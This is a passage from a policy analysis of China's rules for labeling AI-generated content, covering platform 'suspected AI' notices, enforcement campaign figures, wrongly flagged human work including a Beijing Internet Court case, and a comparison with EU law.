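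The text leaves a gap for reposts. Suppose a platform wrongly marks a real drawing with the value 3, and the artist downloads it and posts it on another platform. The first case doesn't fit because the file does not clearly state that the drawing is AI-made, and the other two don't fit because the file contains an implicit label. If the second platform's software treats any "AIGC" field as confirmation, it will label the drawing as AI-made, though the first platform only suspected that it was. The national cybersecurity standards committee has issued six practice guidelines on labeling and detection, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content*, and these may cover reposts. OCPL finds the guidance on detection vague.

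### Labeling on suspicion

The Measures set no fines and leave penalties to other laws. In February 2026, experts were still asking for clearer penalties, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). But Yu warned that the authorities would deal strictly with platforms that repeatedly refuse to correct problems. A platform that leaves AI content unlabeled risks action by its regulator, while one that labels a real drawing as AI usually risks only a complaint from the artist. This encourages platforms to label more, and the "suspected" notice lets them do so without being certain that the content is AI-generated.

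Suppose that a wrong "AI-generated" notice does as much harm as a missing one, and a wrong "suspected" notice only a third as much. Under the threshold rule, using the "suspected" notice lowers the bar for labeling from 50% to 25%. In the earlier example of a million uploads, the platform would label about 10,000 more AI posts and 18,000 more real ones.

But a cautious notice also warns viewers less. If it does half as much good as a firm one, the best threshold for the public is 40%. A platform that mainly wants to satisfy the regulator may get full credit for either notice, so it would keep the threshold at 25% and label many posts that the public would be better off seeing unlabeled.

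The "suspected" notice reduces the harm of a mistaken label only if the platform takes no other action against the post. "Suspected AI" harms a photographer less than a flat statement that AI made the picture. But Chinese platforms also hide posts, limit their reach and suspend accounts when they believe someone failed to declare AI use, so they can penalize a photographer on suspicion alone.

Cautious notices may also spread doubt more widely. Xinhua reports that researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found users' skepticism toward unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the rules took effect. Xinhua presents this as progress, but the figure covers unfamiliar content in general, so people may also be doubting real posts more. Ambiguous labels put viewers off in experiments by Gong and colleagues. Nobody appears to have compared "suspected" and firm notices on real pictures. On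 this evidence, the "suspected" tier probably does less damage per mistake but causes more mistakes, and creators gain little from it while platforms attach penalties to it.

### Tools and label counts

Platforms had labeling tools ready when the rules took effect. Zhang, in *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate*, reports that the video site Bilibili launched its tools in late August 2025. Kuaishou and Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, followed in September. Douyin said it would add a label if the creator didn't, and write the label data into the file. According to Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), Douyin also puts a cautionary tag on content it only suspects is AI-generated. Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app also known as RedNote, gave users a three-step guide to labeling and reserved the right to add labels itself.

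Yu reported that major platforms had labeled more than 220 million posts in about four months, or about 1.8 million a day, and that AI tools had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content at the source. OCPL puts video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million a day, so the platforms' labels would equal about 1.4% of video uploads. The comparison is rough, because the 220 million covers only major platforms but includes text and pictures. Still, if even 3% of uploads were AI-made, platforms would have left more than half of them unlabeled.

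There seem to be no systematic audits of labeling rates on Chinese platforms, only spot checks. OCPL reports that a researcher found many unlabeled AI videos on Xiaohongshu in February 2026. In early June, its author found many more there and in the video feed of the messaging app WeChat. Neither check gives a rate, so labeling on Chinese platforms can't be compared with the 33% rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured for deepfakes on risky subjects on Western platforms.

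Xiaohongshu has gone further than the Measures require. In February 2026 it said it would restrict the distribution of undeclared AI posts, after realistic videos from ByteDance's generator Seedance 2.0 caused an outcry (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). In March, according to TechNode, it threatened to warn ordinary accounts or reduce their traffic for occasional violations, and to permanently ban accounts run entirely by AI. From January to April it acted on more than 800,000 AI-run accounts and nearly 150,000 fake posts made with AI.

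OCPL attributes this to Xiaohongshu's business. People use the app for advice from other people, and automated accounts undermine that. Platforms that earn money from traffic volume may have reason to tolerate more synthetic content. If OCPL is right, the same law produces different amounts of labeling depending on each platform's business.

Tool makers can profit from leaving off visible marks. ByteDance's image and video generator Dreamina puts a visible mark on free users' files and sells unmarked ones to subscribers. The overseas version of Seedance 2.0 adds no visible mark by default, and people in China can use it through a VPN. Xinhua's reporters also found mark-removal tools on sale from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom removal services costing thousands of yuan. Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing center, told Xinhua that content that needs a label on one platform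 may go unnoticed on another after a simple change of format.

### Enforcement campaigns

The CAC enforces labeling mostly through campaigns in which platforms remove content and penalize accounts. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) gives the results of a campaign that ended before the Measures took effect. TechNode (2026) and OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) cover the two later actions aimed specifically at unlabeled AI content. Securities Times's *清朗AI专项行动首阶段成果公布 2.6万余个账号被处置* (证券时报, 2026) and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) give figures for the two phases of the 2026 campaign.

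| Announced | Target | Items removed | Accounts penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI misuse, including poor labeling | over 960,000 | nearly 3,700 |
| February 2026 | Unlabeled AI content | over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| By May 2026 | Unlabeled AI content | not given | over 98,000 |
| July 2026 | AI products and services, including poor labeling | over 6 million | over 26,000 |
| September 2026 | AI-made falsehoods, impersonation, violent or vulgar content, harm to minors | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 |

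These figures show how much the authorities and platforms removed, not how much AI content was labeled. Only the February and May rows are about missing labels, and they may overlap. The September total covers violent videos and impersonations that would have broken the rules even with a label. The campaigns also reached companies behind the content. The first phase in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, and Huawei's app store added a special labeling check.

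A separate scheme requires uploaders to label short videos that mislead viewers, whether or not they used AI. This comes closer to what Meta's Oversight Board wanted after the Biden clip. The scheme has six kinds of label, including "AI-generated", according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 (2026). In July 2026, the CAC named accounts that it had closed or silenced for presenting staged scenes as real, such as a single father delivering meals with his child.

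In about two months, platforms removed 241,000 videos under this scheme, penalized 21,000 accounts and corrected wrong or missing labels more than 1.275 million times. The CAC doesn't count wrong labels and missing labels separately. A count of wrong AI labels alone would be the most useful figure for creators, and the platforms must have the records to produce it.

### Original work treated as AI

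Complaints about wrong labels began almost immediately. In September 2025 Zhang reported that platforms were flagging original paintings, articles and videos as AI-made and then limiting their reach or removing them. OCPL describes Xiaohongshu and Weibo users whose own writing was flagged because it followed a popular template. Digital artists on these platforms keep finding "may contain AI" on their work, and some livestream themselves drawing to prove they made it. These reports don't show how common the mistakes are.

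In the best-documented case, a user surnamed Tang posted just over two hundred characters of advice about work and learning to drive. The platform decided the text contained undeclared AI content, hid it and silenced Tang for a day. Tang appealed to the platform, lost, and sued for breach of contract. The Beijing Internet Court describes the case in a collection of AI rulings, *涉人工智能典型案例* (北京互联网法院, 2025).

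The court accepted that the platform could check posts for AI content and act on what it found. The court also said users should normally offer some evidence that they made a work, such as drafts or source files. But people don't keep drafts of a short answer typed on the spot, so demanding them from Tang would have been unreasonable. The platform controlled both the software and the result, so it had to explain its finding.

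The platform failed to do so. It argued that its method was a technical secret, and it submitted the algorithm's official registration, which the court could not connect to the dispute. Its human reviewers had looked for very obvious signs of human emotion, a standard that the court found unscientific and unconvincing. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the violation from its records. The platform appealed, then withdrew the appeal.

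The ruling gives creators limited help. It concerned a hidden post and a silenced account, so it doesn't settle what a platform owes someone whose post only gets a "suspected" notice. An illustrator, unlike Tang, would probably have to produce layered files or sketches. Few people will sue over a one-day ban. The Measures contain no appeals procedure, so a creator depends first on whatever process the platform offers. In a November 2026 summary of the case, the court added that platforms should explain, in terms users can understand, how the algorithm works and how to get errors corrected.

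People increasingly sue platforms over penalties. The same court received 311 such cases in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026, according to China National Radio (2026). These cases cover online shopping and livestreaming as well as social media, and the court did not report how many involved AI labels.

Creators can avoid the risk by falsely declaring that they used AI. Xiaohongshu restricts AI posts that users fail to declare, so a writer whose style often triggers the classifier may be safer accepting a "may be AI-generated" notice on work they wrote themselves. Instagram's December 2026 rule creates the same incentive, but in China the penalty can extend to the whole account.

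Suspicion also spreads without any platform label. *疯魔化的AI对赌事件* (脑极体, 2026) recounts how an illustrator accused of using AI redrew a picture on a livestream in September 2026 for a 4,100-yuan wager, with six hours to finish and ten thousand people watching. In December the painter Li Chen, who drew 128 illustrations for a school textbook series, posted a work and commented that everyone now suspected him of using AI too. A report on the Sina news site describes mostly supportive replies, some from people who recognized his style from their schoolbooks, but a less famous artist can't count on such support. Neither accusation came from a platform, so better classifiers would not have prevented them, though frequent "suspected" notices may encourage viewers to make such accusations.

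### China and the EU compared

| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | AI tool makers, app stores, platforms and everyone who posts AI content | AI tool makers and professional users; very large platforms only through a general duty to reduce risks |
| What must be labeled | All AI-made text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that people post | Deepfakes and some text on public matters; tool makers must also mark most output in a machine-readable way |
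| What the platform must do with an upload | Check the metadata, add one of three notices and write the result into the file | Nothing specific, though prominent labels are one way to reduce risks |
| What happens to a wrong label | No procedure in the Measures; the platform's own appeal, then a lawsuit | A right to complain if the platform also limits or removes the post; unclear for a label alone |

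Chinese law is much stricter than the EU's AI Act about a picture of an invented flood. Even someone who posts it for fun must declare that it is synthetic, which the AI Act doesn't require, and the platform must check the file's metadata, label the picture and pass the information on. These rules should catch careless uploaders, but a 9.9-yuan removal tool can defeat the metadata check.

If a platform mistakenly limits the reach of a real flood photo, the photographer is better off in the EU, where the law guarantees an explanation and a human review. In China, the photographer would have to go through the platform's own appeal process and perhaps a court, and should keep the original camera file.
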